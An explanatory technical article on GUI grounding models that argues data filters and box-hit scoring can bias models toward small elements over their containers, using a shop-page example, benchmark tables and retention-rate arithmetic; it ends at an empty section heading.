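# How training-data selection biases grounding models, and the preference for small elements over their containers

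## What is a grounding model, and how is it trained and scored?

A grounding model is an AI model that takes an image and an instruction and returns the location in the image that the instruction refers to. The image is usually a screenshot of a graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, menus and buttons people use to operate software. The location is either a point to click or a rectangular box around one element. An element is any distinct part of the interface, such as an icon, a label, a row or a whole panel. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, and train it further on examples that each contain a screenshot, an instruction and the correct location.

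Developers of grounding models rarely train on every example they collect. Li, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *GoClick*, cut a raw collection of 10.8 million examples to 3.8 million and got a more accurate model from the smaller set. But selection can also teach a model unwanted habits. Small-element bias may be one such habit. A model with this bias chooses a smaller element when the user means a larger one, often its container, and does so more often than the instructions warrant.

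Computer-use agents, programs that operate software on a person's behalf, depend on grounding for nearly every click. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling out online forms and updating customer records among that model's uses. Some agents use a planner, which decides in words what to do next, and a separate grounding model, which finds where to click. Others use one model for both. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents across six platforms and concluded that accurate grounding was critical to whether a task succeeded.

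Separating planning from grounding lets researchers measure how much grounding affects results. *UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) had three general-purpose models of the time describe the next action in words only, then passed the description to a specialised grounding model. The share of clicks that landed close enough to the right place rose two- to fivefold, to between 25% and 27%. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whole tasks and raised success from 5% to 27% on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, by giving general models better grounding. General models have since become good at locating elements themselves, but even with a sound plan, a wrong location still means clicking on something else. *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a safety problem because grounding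 errors tend to cause clicks on unintended and possibly harmful elements, which do more damage than a refusal would.

### One screenshot, several plausible answers

Suppose the screenshot shows an online shop and measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. One of the products is a blue kettle. Its card is a rectangle with a picture at the top, a title below it and a "Buy" button near the bottom right corner. The instruction is "Buy the blue kettle". Any point on the button is a correct answer.

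| Element | Size in pixels | Share of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Product card | 300 × 400 | 5.8% |
| Picture | 260 × 220 | 2.8% |
| Title | 260 × 40 | 0.5% |
| "Buy" button | 100 × 40 | 0.2% |

The card is a container, an element that encloses others, and the picture, title and button are its child elements. Most interfaces are nested like this. In the shop page's code, the card is a node in a tree, with its child elements on branches below it. The card is itself inside a grid of products, which is inside the main panel. So a point on the button is also on the card, the grid and the panel.

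If the instruction is "Open the blue kettle" instead, more than one element could be correct, because in many shops the picture and the title both link to the product's page, and in some the whole card does. "Select the blue kettle" might mean the card, if the shop lets customers mark products for comparison. The screenshot alone often doesn't show whether the user means the card or something inside it. Li Chen and colleagues state that they do not assume an instruction picks out a single element, but that they train and score their model only against the one box that comes with each example.

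That box marks the target. A distractor is any other element that a model selects or might plausibly select. If the instruction is "Select the card for the blue kettle", the card is the target and the "Buy" button is a distractor. Clicking the button may place an order.

### Where the boxes come from

Drawing millions of boxes by hand would cost too much, so developers mostly extract them from software. A web browser keeps a tree of the page's elements, called the Document Object Model (DOM), with coordinates for each one. Li Chen and colleagues ran a browser-based imitation of Windows 11 and used its DOM to extract 54,425 examples from 2,013 screenshots without human annotation. They recorded the element their script had just acted on, plus every visible element whose declared role marked it as interactive.

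Desktop programs have no DOM, but many expose an accessibility tree, a description of the interface intended for screen readers. Nayak and colleagues warn that these trees are often inconsistent and incomplete. Android apps have layout files that can be used in the same way. Where no usable code exists, a detector can propose boxes from the pixels alone. OmniParser is a common choice, and Xie, Deng and colleagues ran it over raw screenshots of real applications. *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead used OmniParser to filter noisy metadata, discarding boxes that poorly matched its detections.

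People still draw the boxes for many benchmarks. UI-Vision's annotators labelled 71 elements per screenshot on average. OSWorld-G, a benchmark by Xie, Deng and colleagues, has 564 examples, each of which took about half an hour of human work.

The instruction is usually written after the element has a box. For *WinDOM*, a language model received a crop of the screenshot and the element's role and name, then wrote a short command for the element. A second pass kept, edited or rejected the command. *GroundGUI*'s pipeline for screenshots follows the same order. An element without a box therefore gets no instruction and can't become a target in a dataset built this way.

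### Two stages of training

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce annotated answers written as text containing coordinates. Li Chen and colleagues use a grid from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, and in the plain version of their method the annotated answer is the centre of the target's box. If the top left corner of the kettle's card is 400 pixels from the left of the screen and 300 from the top, the card's centre is "286, 463" on that grid, and the centre of the "Buy" button is "328, 611". Training raises the probability that the model produces the annotated digits when given the matching screenshot and instruction.

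This calculation doesn't use the box's width or height, so a large box and a small one with the same centre produce the same training example. The centre of the card also falls on the kettle's picture, so a model trained on points can answer correctly for the card without any sign that it distinguished the card from the picture.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model has no answer to copy. It makes several attempts at the same example, eight in the case of *GroundGUI*. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its point falls inside the target's box and 0 if it falls outside. Training then makes the attempts that did better than the rest of the group more probable and the others less probable. If all eight miss or all eight hit, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The best-known method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimization),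 and *GroundGUI* uses a closely related one. The size of the box does matter in this stage, because more points fall inside a larger box.

Xie and colleagues report scores for *GroundGUI* after each training stage, and most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 49.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software. Supervised fine-tuning on about 633,000 instructions raised the score to 62.4%. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 examples then raised it to 63.4%, and a variant with an extra step between the two stages reached 63.9%.

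The score also depended on the supervised data. The same starting model reached 52.8% after fine-tuning on one rival public dataset and 58.5% on another. The three datasets differ in size, accuracy and content, so the comparison doesn't show which property mattered. It does show that the choice of data can change the score by almost ten points when the starting model stays the same.

### Scoring and benchmarks

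Most benchmarks score a prediction with the same test that supplies the reward. If the target's box runs from *x*₁ to *x*₂ across the screen and from *y*₁ to *y*₂ down it, a predicted point (*x*, *y*) is correct when

*x*₁ ≤ *x* ≤ *x*₂ and *y*₁ ≤ *y* ≤ *y*₂.

Accuracy is the share of instructions for which the predicted point falls inside the target's bounding box. This scoring suits clicking, because pressing any part of a button usually has the same effect. But a click on a button inside a card falls within both boxes, so the score can't distinguish a click meant for the card from one meant for the button.

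Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two boxes instead. It is the area that they share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(*A*, *B*) = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*).

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. When one box is inside the other, IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger, so the "Buy" button and the card have an IoU of 4,000 / 120,000, or about 0.03, and the picture and the card have an IoU of 0.48. IoU only works for models that return a box, and many grounding models don't. It is also used to prepare data, as in the cleaning step of *GroundGUI*, which removes boxes whose IoU with OmniParser's detections is below 0.5.

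Five benchmarks recur in this field, and the best scores on them as of late 2026 come from three sources. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model for operating phones and computers, reports two of these scores. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) reports another two, using a method that zooms in on the first prediction and consults a second model when the zoomed and unzoomed answers disagree. The fifth score is OpenAI's.

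| Benchmark | Contents | Best score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | Text and icons on everyday phone, desktop and web screens | 97.5% | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 instructions for professional software at high resolution | 92.7% | OpenAI |
| MMBench-GUI, level 2 | Basic and advanced instructions on six platforms | 92.6% | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
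| OSWorld-G, refined wording | 564 desktop examples, 54 of them impossible to carry out | 88.4% on the 510 possible ones | Phoulady and Phoulady |
| UI-Vision, element grounding | 5,479 instructions across 83 desktop applications | 72.3% | Phoulady and Phoulady |

Of these benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro depends most on skill with small elements. Li, Meng and colleagues report in *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) that its targets fill 0.07% of the screen on average. On the shop's screenshot, a target of that size would be a square about 38 pixels wide, with little more than a third of the area of the "Buy" button. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools. The best specialised system, *GroundCascade*, led the official leaderboard in early November with 85.3%.

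OSWorld-G covers a wider range of targets. Its examples come from desktop tasks, and 252 of them test layout understanding, a category that includes tabs, menus, panels and other containers. The refined version rewords the instructions so that they need no specialist knowledge of the software. Its scores are not always comparable, because some developers count the impossible requests and others leave them out. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 79.1% for its larger model, probably over all 564 examples, so that score is hard to compare with the 88.4% in the table.

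Scores have risen fastest on UI-Vision, where the best model scored 25.5% at launch in 2025. The benchmark's instructions come in a basic form that names the element, a functional form that describes what the element does, and a spatial form such as "What is directly above the 'Exit' button?" The 72.3% is an average over the three forms and covers only individual elements. UI-Vision also has a separate test of 311 larger regions, each a group of five to ten elements. The model must return a box, which is scored by IoU, and the best model at launch averaged 0.31. This smaller test is more informative about containers than the 72.3%.

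### Shortcuts

A model can score well on a benchmark by learning a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of how the data were put together but fails elsewhere. In a standard example from 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs. They found that it recognised horses partly by a line of text, a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The test photographs came from the same collection and included the same tags, so relying on the tag did not lower test accuracy.

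The equivalent rule for a grounding model would be "pick the small element". A training set might contain thousands of shop pages in which the targets are nearly always buttons, titles and icons, and only a handful of instructions refer to a whole card. A model that never chose a card would score almost as well on this data as one that worked out what each instruction meant, because the two would differ only when an instruction referred to a card.

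## What does a preference for small elements look like, and why can scoring hide it?

Most benchmarks use box-hit scoring, which counts a click as correct if it lands inside the target's box. A click on a card's picture, title or button therefore counts as a click on the card, so a model that never chose a card would lose very little of its score, even on instructions that refer to cards.

### Three mistakes on one card

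Take the instruction "Select the card for the blue kettle". A model can go wrong in three ways:

- It chooses a child element, such as the title or the "Buy" button, although the user means the whole card.
- It chooses a small element outside the card, such as the search icon at the top of the page.
- It aims at the card and misses, so the point lands in the gap between two cards.

Only the choice of a child element is a true container case, because the model has found the right product but picked the wrong level of the tree. Clicking the search icon may also reflect a preference for small elements, but it could just as easily result from misreading the instruction. A click in the gap is an aiming error, not evidence of a preference. Box-hit scoring counts the search icon and the gap as errors but the kettle's "Buy" button as a success, so the container case never appears in an error count.

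Detailed error analyses can also miss this preference. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) collected 161,640 predictions from ten grounding models and sorted the wrong clicks into four groups, by whether they hit another element or the background and whether they fell near the target or far from it. A click on the background near the target suggests poor aim, while a click on a distant element suggests that the model chose the wrong element. A click on a neighbouring element could be either. But the analysis covers only clicks outside the target's box, so if the target is the kettle's card, a click on its "Buy" button would not fall into any of the four groups.

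A model has a small-element bias if it chooses child elements more often than users mean them. Suppose that in 100 instructions, users mean a card 50 times and an element inside the card 50 times. A model that makes ten mistakes in each direction still chooses the card 50 times, so it confuses the two levels without preferring either. A model that chooses the card only 20 times is biased, because it picks child elements 80 times when users meant them only 50 times. If users had meant child elements 80 times, picking them 80 times would not show a bias.

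### Why clicking the child never loses

Suppose a model has narrowed the answer down to the card or its "Buy" button, but can't tell which one the user means. Box-hit scoring gives these results:

| Where the click lands | Score if the user means the button | Score if the user means the card |
|---|---|---|
| On the button | 1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere on the card | 0 | 1 |
| Outside the card | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the user means the card. A click on the button scores (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1 on average, and a click elsewhere on the card scores *p*. The button is the better choice unless *p* is exactly 1, when the two are equal. Even a model that assigns 99% probability to the card scores slightly higher on average by clicking the button.

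The argument extends to several child elements. If the user might mean the card, the picture or the button, the chance that a click on the picture is scored correct is the probability that the user meant the card plus the probability that they meant the picture. The best choice is therefore to click the most likely child, and clicking a bare patch of the card is never better.

This assumes that clicks land where the model aims them. The button is near the card's corner, so an inaccurate click there could miss the card altogether, which is less likely with a click aimed at the card's centre. Suppose a click aimed at the button hits it 90% of the time and misses the card 2% of the time, while a click aimed at the centre always hits the card but never the button. Aiming at the button then scores 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.98*p* on average, and aiming at the centre scores *p*. Aiming at the button still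 scores higher until *p* reaches about 0.98.

The arithmetic shows that a box-hit benchmark wouldn't penalize a model with this bias in the container case. It doesn't show that real models have the bias, because it relies only on the scoring rule, which supervised fine-tuning on points doesn't use.

Scoring does penalise the opposite mistake. If the user means the button and the model clicks the centre of the card, the click misses. So among nested elements, the error count includes choices that were too large but omits those that were too small. A researcher who looked only at failed predictions could conclude that a model favours containers when it actually favours the small elements inside them.

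Looking at the successful clicks helps only partly, because a click at the centre of the card is also on the picture and could reflect either choice. A click on the button is harder to explain as an attempt at the card, because the button is far from the centre.

### What changes when the model returns a box

With a box, the model has to commit to a size. Let *s* be the child's area divided by the container's area, which is also the IoU of their two boxes. If the score is the IoU itself, the expected scores are

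child's box: (1 − *p*) + *ps*

container's box: *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2*p*)(1 − *s*). The child is smaller than the container, so 1 − *s* is positive, and the child's box scores higher exactly when *p* is below one half. The model now does best by choosing the element the user is more likely to mean.

For the "Buy" button and the card, *s* is about 0.03. The table compares the expected scores for clicks and boxes.

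| Probability that the user means the card | Click on the button | Click elsewhere on the card | Box around the button | Box around the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

*s* affects how much a wrong choice lowers the score, but it doesn't change the threshold. The picture fills 48% of the card. When *p* is 0.8, a box around the picture scores 0.58 and a box around the card scores 0.90. That gap is much smaller than the one between the scores for the button and the card.

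Choosing a box between the two sizes doesn't improve the expected score either. A box that contains the picture and covers a fraction *t* of the card has an expected score of (1 − *p*)*s*/*t* + *pt*. Plotted against *t*, this curves upwards, so its highest value is always at one end, where the box fits either the picture or the card exactly.

However, many evaluations only check whether IoU passes a threshold, which brings part of the problem back. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), evaluations often report the share of predictions with an IoU above 0.5. A box that contains the picture and covers 60% of the card has an IoU of 0.79 with the picture and 0.60 with the card, so it passes whichever one the user means. Such a box exists whenever the child fills more than a quarter of its container, which the "Buy" button is far too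 small to do.

*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for tasks that require a box. The predicted box must cover at least 90% of the target, and at least 70% of the predicted box must lie on the target. A box around the picture fails because it covers only 48% of the card. When the target is a container, a box around a child element can pass only if the child fills at least 90% of the container.

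### When the wrong level does harm

Choosing a child instead of its container is often harmless. If a whole card is a link, a click on the picture still opens the product's page. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) carried out three models' predicted clicks on a working code-hosting site and online shop. In the shop, the picture and the title on a product card opened the same page. On both sites, clicks at the exact centre of the target led to a different result in under 2% of cases, and clicks that box-hit scoring accepted did so no more often. Some clicks outside the box also had the intended effect.

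Those results are reassuring about ordinary links and buttons. But the targets were interactive elements with visible text, and probably included few cards or panels that hold several controls with different effects, where choosing an element at the wrong level matters most.

The clearest harm occurs when the child triggers its own action. A click on "Buy" may place an order when the user only wanted to select the kettle for comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar accident with two separate buttons, in which a model clicks "Pay now" although the user asked to review an invoice. Box-hit scoring would mark that click wrong because the buttons don't overlap, but would mark it correct if the target were a panel with "Pay now" inside it.

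Selecting, dragging and outlining also depend on the level. In a design program, clicking a label inside a panel may select only the label, and dragging then pulls it out of the panel. To outline a region for a screenshot, the model needs two opposite corners, so no single point inside the region is enough.

PointerBench has 134 tasks in which the model must draw a tight box around a stretch of text or a field in a document. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 56.0%, Claude Opus 5 on 50.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 30.6%. Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2% when it only had to point to a word. Specialised grounding models that return only points scored 0% because of their output format, not because they prefer small elements. GUI-G2-7B, a specialised model that returns boxes, scored 12.7%. Sacco and colleagues don't report whether the failed boxes were too small, too large or in the wrong place, so the scores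 show that drawing boxes is hard, but not whether models tend to draw them too small or too large.

### Results on regions and layouts

UI-Vision's layout test comes closer to the container case because it scores boxes around regions such as "Formatting Tools". Nayak and colleagues built the test by giving a language model the boxes that people had drawn around individual elements. The model grouped the elements, named each group and computed a box around it, and people then removed the examples that didn't make sense.

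The results include precision and recall as well as IoU. Precision normally means the share of the predicted box that lies on the target, and recall means the share of the target that the predicted box covers. If the target is a toolbar, a box around just one of its buttons would have high precision and low recall.

| Model | Type | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 30.8% | 67.8% | 36.9% |
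| OS-Atlas-7B | Specialised | 28.2% | 66.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | General | 24.3% | 65.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 17.6% | 31.5% | 34.1% |
| CogAgent-9B | Specialised | 6.2% | 8.0% | 42.9% |
| SeeClick-9.6B | Specialised | 5.1% | 6.3% | 30.1% |

The top three rows have the pattern that undersized boxes would produce. CogAgent and SeeClick have the reverse pattern, which suggests their boxes are much larger than the region or far off to one side. Both are specialised models, so training on interfaces doesn't make every model draw small boxes.

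The most direct description of small-element bias in this literature comes from the error cases of Nayak and colleagues, who write that uncertain open-source models tend to select smaller elements that share a word with the instruction. In their example, OS-Atlas-7B chose an item labelled "Design" because the word appeared in the description of a larger region. They don't count how often this happened, and size may not be the cause. Small elements have labels more often than regions do, so a model that only matched words would also favor small elements.

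They also suspect that specialised models lack training data about larger groups, but one comparison in their own results complicates this conjecture. OS-Atlas-7B, which was built on Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 28.2% against the base model's 24.3%, so its extra training on interfaces didn't ruin its ability to locate regions.

According to the same analysis, general models failed differently, typically drawing boxes that enclosed the region but were too large. However, a box that encloses the whole region has a recall of 100%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's average recall was 36.9%, so the illustrated cases may not be typical. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), which tests groups of two to five elements, found a similar problem in the later Gemini 2.5 Pro, which usually located the right area but drew boxes that were too loose or shifted to one side. Qwen3-VL-32B drew tight boxes around the wrong elements, apparently favouring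 whatever stood out visually. Neither model's errors, as described, amount to a general preference for small elements.

The 252 examples in OSWorld-G's layout category cover 14 types of element, including panels, toolbars, lists, dialogs and sidebars. Newer scores come from Xie, Tian and colleagues; *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026), which introduces the GUI-Owl-1.5 models; and *RISE* (2026), which trains GUI-Owl further.

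| Model | Source of scores | Text matching | Element recognition | Layout understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | Xie, Deng and colleagues | 69.4% | 60.6% | 62.9% |
| Jedi-7B | Xie, Deng and colleagues | 65.9% | 55.5% | 57.7% |
| GTA1-32B | Xie, Tian and colleagues | 63.2% | 78.4% | 73.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | *RISE* | 73.9% | 73.6% | 70.8% |
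| RISE (GUI-Owl-8B), refined wording | *RISE* | 86.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

These scores show no particular weakness on layouts. All 13 models that Xie, Deng and colleagues tested did better on layout understanding than on recognising icons, images and buttons, though the gap was small for the newer models other than GTA1-32B.

But the category is a poor test of the container case. In one of its examples, "Close the top notification bar", the model has to recognise the bar to choose among several close buttons, but the target is a small button on the bar. The categories also overlap, since their counts add up to 1,065 in a benchmark of 564 examples. When the target is a panel, box-hit scoring accepts a click on any of its child elements. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) isolates containment better, with pairs of instructions that differ only in a word such as "inside" or "outside".

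### Why large targets still score higher

If models preferred small elements, one might expect them to do worse on large targets. Accuracy by target size usually shows the opposite. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Seg2Click*, trained models to mark the area where a click would work and then click its centre. They divided ScreenSpot-Pro's targets into three groups by the share of the screen that each target fills:

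| Share of the screen | Number of targets | Smallest model (0.8B) | Largest model (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01% | 259 | 9.3% | 23.2% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,062 | 46.3% | 58.1% |
| Over 0.1% | 260 | 70.8% | 75.4% |

Nayak and colleagues found the same trend on UI-Vision, both for clicks on elements and for boxes around regions.

Part of the explanation is that the same error matters less on a larger element. If a model aims at the centre of the "Buy" button and clicks 30 pixels too low, it misses, because the button extends only 20 pixels below its centre. A click 30 pixels below the centre of the card still lands inside the card. The same is true of boxes, since a correctly sized box placed 10 pixels too far left has an IoU of 0.82 for the button and 0.94 for the card.

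The word "large" is also misleading here. Wang and Huang's largest group starts at 0.1% of the screen, which on the shop's screenshot is a square about 46 pixels wide. The "Buy" button fills 0.2%, so it would belong in that group, and the card is 58 times the group's minimum size. The comparison is mostly between tiny controls and ordinary ones, and the largest group includes both buttons and containers.

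Even with real containers in the top group, a strongly biased model could score high accuracy. Suppose a model receives 100 instructions that mean a card and 100 that mean a button. For 40 of the cards it chooses the "Buy" button instead, but every point still lands inside the card's box, so it scores 100% on cards. It misses ten of the buttons and scores 90% on those. Box-hit accuracy is higher for the large targets, although the model picked the wrong level for 40% of them. If the model had to return boxes, and drew each one perfectly around the element it chose except for the ten that missed their buttons entirely, its average IoU would be 0.61 on the cards and 0.90 on the buttons.

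## How can the choice of supervised examples create the bias?

A model can learn to prefer small elements if its training examples refer to containers less often than users do. Developers rarely exclude containers on purpose, but several of the rules they use to remove broken boxes, trivial examples and duplicates are likely to remove large targets more often than small ones.

### How a filter shifts the odds

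Take the instructions that could mean either a card or an element inside it, such as "Select the blue kettle", and let *p* be the share that really mean the card. A filter keeps a fraction *a* of the examples whose target is the card and a fraction *b* of those whose target is a child element. These fractions are retention rates. In the data that remain, the card's share is

*q* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

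Suppose the card is the target in 600 of 1,000 such examples, and the filter keeps 10% of those and 60% of the other 400, where the target is a child element. That leaves 60 card examples and 240 child-element examples, so the card's share drops from 60% to 20%.

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to match the proportions in its training data. If the model can't tell these examples apart, it learns to give the card a probability of 0.2 after filtering. By the IoU calculation above, the best box is the one around the likelier element, which filtering changes from the card to the child element. A model that always returns its most probable answer would therefore stop choosing the card entirely, after choosing it every time before filtering, although users still mean the card 60% of the time.

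For the card and its "Buy" button, the average IoU on these instructions would fall from 0.61 to 0.42. If the model returned clicks instead of boxes, box-hit accuracy would rise from 60% to 100%, because a click on the button counts as correct for both elements. A developer who judged the filter by a box-hit benchmark would see only an improvement.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*a* / *b*).

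So only the ratio of the two retention rates matters. When *p* is 0.6, the child element becomes the more likely answer once *a*/*b* falls below two thirds. A filter that kept 95% of child elements and 60% of cards would be enough. Ratios multiply when one filter follows another, so three filters that each keep cards at half the rate of child elements give a combined ratio of one eighth.

| Share of instructions that mean the card | Card's share after filtering, *a*/*b* = 1 | *a*/*b* = 1/2 | *a*/*b* = 1/6 |
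|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula's biggest assumption is that neither the image nor the words reveal which level the user means. If the instruction is "Select the card for the blue kettle", *p* is 1 however many card examples the filter removes, and a model that understands the word "card" would still choose correctly. The model might understand the word less well after seeing fewer cards, but the formula doesn't cover that effect.

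The calculation also assumes that the unfiltered data match what users mean, that the model reproduces the proportions in its training data, and that ambiguous examples stay in the data. Some developers remove them. For example, *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025) describes a final step in which GPT-4o mini keeps only examples whose instruction clearly identifies the correct element. The model's response to "Select the blue kettle" then depends on how it generalises from clearer instructions, which the formula can't predict.

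The rates of 10% and 60% are illustrative. None of the pipelines described below comes with measured retention rates for containers and child elements.

### Keeping only the innermost elements

The clearest example of a rule against containers comes from Microsoft's Phi-Ground models. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team rendered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and first kept elements that looked interactive, such as links, buttons, images and elements whose code responded to clicks. A product card that is itself a link would pass this first filter.

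A later step deletes any box that completely encloses several others, on the grounds that such boxes are typically containers for a group of related buttons. On the shop's page, this step would remove the card and keep the picture and the button. With *a* at zero, *q* is also zero for every ambiguous instruction.

Common Crawl supplied 60% of the examples in the training mix, and those examples had no containers as targets. Suppose the other 40% kept every container, ambiguous instructions were equally common in both parts, and users giving those instructions meant the card 60% of the time. The card would still be the target for only 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of ambiguous instructions in the whole mix, so one large source without containers can outweigh several that include them.

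Some rules unrelated to nesting may have a similar effect. The Phi-Ground pipeline discards very elongated boxes because they tend to be sentences that nobody can click. But a 40-pixel-high toolbar across the top of the shop's page is 48 times as wide as it is tall, so it could easily fail the same test. Table rows are also long and thin.

Li and colleagues removed boxes that extend beyond the edge of the image when they cleaned the data for *GoClick*. This can favor small elements, because tall ones run past the edge more often on a scrolling page. If the page stops at a random position, an element of height *h* that is at least partly visible on a screen of height *H* fits entirely on the screen with probability (*H* − *h*) / (*H* + *h*). This is 46% for the kettle's card and 93% for its "Buy" button. If the source records full boxes instead of trimming them at the edge, this rule alone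 would lower the card's share from 0.6 to 0.43, which is enough to make the child element the more likely answer.

Filters on wording may also contribute to the bias. *GUI-C2* (2026) keeps only instructions that begin with a verb and contain at least three tokens (words or parts of words), to remove examples that a model could solve by matching a label. This rule would remove an instruction that read "Formatting Tools", the name of a region in the layout test by Nayak and colleagues. People tend to refer to regions by name but describe actions on controls, so the rule probably removes a larger share of container examples than button examples, though this is a conjecture.

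Checking whether filtering removes containers would require knowing which targets are containers, but many datasets store their boxes as a flat list. *GUI-Primitives* lists as a limitation that real interface datasets lack parent–child information. According to *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026), collections with a full hierarchy mostly cover phones and the web, so its training method approximates the hierarchy by repeatedly splitting a flat set of boxes into compact groups. *ScreenParse* (2026) records the parent and children of each web page element when it extracts the boxes. With data like that, a developer could count the containers before and after every filter.

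### Treating large boxes as errors

Automatically extracted boxes need checking. *GTA1* (2025), which introduces a family of grounding models, attributes misaligned boxes to animations, timing and rendering delays, and compares the boxes with those that OmniParser detects in the screenshot. But OmniParser mainly detects elements such as text and icons, so an accurate box around a container may have no match.

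Suppose OmniParser detects the picture, the title and the button on the kettle's card but not the card itself. The card's best match is the picture, with an IoU of 0.48. That is just below the cut-off of 0.5 that Xie, Tian and colleagues used for *GroundGUI*, so the card would be dropped and its three child elements kept.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POINTS-GUI-G*, use a more forgiving check. For an annotated box *B* and detected boxes *D*₁ to *D*ₙ, they calculate a coverage score,

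*S* = [area(*B* ∩ *D*₁) + … + area(*B* ∩ *D*ₙ)] / area(*B*),

and keep the example if *S* reaches a threshold. The button scores 1. The card scores 0.60 if OmniParser finds all three child elements, but only 0.12 if it misses the picture. Empty space inside a container counts against it, so a roomy panel could fail even if OmniParser found everything on it.

Other developers set explicit limits on size. In *Gelato*, Awadalla, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) built the Click-100k dataset to train a grounding model. Some of their sources recorded clicks without boxes, so they used OmniParser to supply them. They then dropped any of these boxes that covered more than 5% of the screen, because boxes that large were often detection errors. They didn't apply this limit to sources that came with their own boxes. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026) sets much wider limits, and *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) excludes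 small targets instead of large ones.

| Rule | Card (5.8% of the screen) | Picture (2.8%) | Title (0.5%) | "Buy" button (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boxes over 5% (Awadalla and colleagues, some sources) | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Remove boxes under 0.1% or over 90% (*Measure Twice, Click Once*) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Remove boxes under 1% (*GUI-Spotlight*) | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |

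The last rule would push a model towards containers. If the choice is between the card and the button, *b* is zero and *q* is 1. So size limits have no general tendency to favour small elements, and the direction of the bias depends on which errors the developer was worried about.

### Removing what a weaker model already gets right

Awadalla and colleagues assembled Click-100k from eight public sources, with at most 50,000 examples from each, and then added material from professional software. They found two main problems in the public data. Many examples were trivial, such as clicks on obvious links, and in others the instruction didn't match the target. They used two weaker grounding models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SE-GUI-3B, to identify examples that were too easy, and two stronger ones, GTA1-7B and UI-Venus-7B, to identify mismatches.

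This was tested by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 examples balanced across sources. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was highest with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge of difficulty and GTA1-7B as the judge of alignment, at nine points above the result with unfiltered data.

A filter of this kind removes large targets more often than small ones, even if it doesn't measure size, because large targets are easier to hit. Suppose the weaker model aims at the right element 90% of the time, and its clicks scatter around the element's centre with a standard deviation of 30 pixels in each direction. When it aims at the right element, it hits the card practically every time but the button only 45% of the time. It therefore gets 90% of the card examples right but only 40% of the button examples. If the developer deletes everything the weaker model got right, 10% of the cards and 60% of the buttons remain.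 These are the retention rates that lowered the card's share from 0.6 to 0.2.

Nested elements make the problem worse. If the target is a card and the weaker model clicks the "Buy" button inside it, the example looks easy because the click still lands within the card. The filter would then delete an example that could have taught the model to distinguish a container from the elements inside it.

The check for mismatches may work in the opposite direction. This argument, like the previous one, assumes box-hit scoring, which counts a judge's answer as correct when it lands in the target's box. Such scoring penalises only choices that are too large, so the check would delete some child elements while sparing containers. Nobody has reported which effect is larger.

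A filter can avoid part of this problem if it uses a box from the weaker model. The training pipeline that removed ambiguous instructions with GPT-4o mini also used a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to draw boxes for candidate examples from a pool of 4.8 million. If a developer compares such boxes with the target by IoU, a box around the button fails when the target is the card, and the example stays in the data as a difficult one.

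### Favouring icons and crowded screens

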